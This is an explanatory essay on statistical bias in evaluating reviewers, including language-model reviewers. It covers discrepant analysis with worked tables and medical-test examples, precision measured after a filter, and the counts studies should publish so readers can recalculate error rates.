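Rechecking a reference list only where a reviewer disagrees with it favours the reviewer. Suppose 200 modules are already labelled correct or buggy, and a reviewer classifies them again. The reviewer is right on 80% of the modules, the existing labels are right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

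| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 144 | 36 |
| Label wrong | 16 | 4 |

The reviewer agrees with the labels on 148 of 200 modules, so its apparent accuracy is 74%. An expert who never makes mistakes then re-examines the 52 disputes and sides with the reviewer on 16. This raises the reviewer's apparent accuracy to 82%, although its true accuracy is 80%, because four modules that the reviewer and the labels both got wrong were never re-examined and still count as successes.

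A second look of this kind can only raise the reviewer's score. Here it brings the score closer to the truth, but that result assumes the expert makes no mistakes. If the expert also gave in to the reviewer's argument on half of the other 36 disputes, the score would rise to 91%.

Medical researchers argued about this method, called *discrepant analysis*, in the 1990s. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, describe its use for tests that may detect infections the reference test misses. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that it usually makes a test look better than it is. Defenders argued that its estimates of specificity were still less biased than those from comparison with an imperfect reference. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected that claim and objected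 on principle to letting a new test help decide who is truly ill. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the method's problems.

*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* shows how much better the method can make a test look. A test for the bacterium *Chlamydophila pneumoniae* disagreed with the reference on three of 58 samples, giving a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96%. Retesting those three samples raised both figures to 100%. The published tables are not quite consistent, because the second covers 57 samples and has more positives than three retests could explain.

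Evaluations of language-model reviewers can be biased in the same way. Mahmud's human check, for example, covered only the explanations labeled spurious. Adding confirmed extra findings to a reference list has a similar effect if nobody checks the existing matches. Researchers can avoid the bias by also re-examining a random sample of the agreements. In the example, checking a quarter of the 148 agreements would turn up one of the four shared mistakes on average.

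### Precision after a filter

When a system filters its own findings, its error rate covers only the ones it keeps. Kwon writes this rate as

$$\hat\varepsilon(\pi) = \frac{|\{x \in K(\pi) : e(x)=1\}|}{|K(\pi)|}$$

Here $\pi$ is the rule for keeping findings, $K(\pi)$ is the set that it keeps, and $e(x)$ is 1 if finding $x$ is wrong. Precision is one minus this rate. Two made-up filters, applied to the same 100 findings, reach the same precision at very different costs:

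| | Real findings kept | False findings kept | Precision | Real findings deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 |
| Careful filter | 54 | 6 | 90% | 6 |
| Crude filter | 27 | 3 | 90% | 33 |

Bianchi and colleagues' 83.2% is a precision of this kind, because a second GPT-5 model had already removed suspected false alarms. Their recall test ran the whole system, so it counts any planted mistakes that the second model removed as missed, but it doesn't separate them from those the first model never found.

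Kwon recommends not treating a review as complete until someone has audited its deletions. For a large system, a random sample of the deleted findings would be enough to estimate how many were real.

### Figures that let readers recalculate the rate

A study can't anticipate every definition of "real" that its readers might prefer, but it can publish the counts behind its own rate.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
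|---|---|
| How the artifacts were chosen, and how many were known to be correct | See where the rate applies and calculate the false-rejection rate |
| Numbers of findings returned, merged, deleted and sampled | See how much was removed before anyone calculated precision |
| Number of findings with each verdict, including undecided ones, for every artifact | Apply another scoring rule, set bounds and calculate a margin that allows for clustering |
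| Each judge's verdicts from before any discussion | Measure agreement or estimate the judges' error rates |
| Numbers of real and false findings that a model judge accepted and rejected, for each reviewer | Correct for the judge's mistakes |
| Results of checks on unflagged artifacts, deleted findings and undisputed verdicts | Estimate recall and look for the three biases |
| Results of each repeated run on each artifact | Separate a reviewer's advantage from luck |

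Most of these figures take little space. For Bianchi and colleagues' study, a 60-row table of the numbers of reported and confirmed mistakes in each paper would let readers estimate the correlation from the data instead of assuming it is 0.2.
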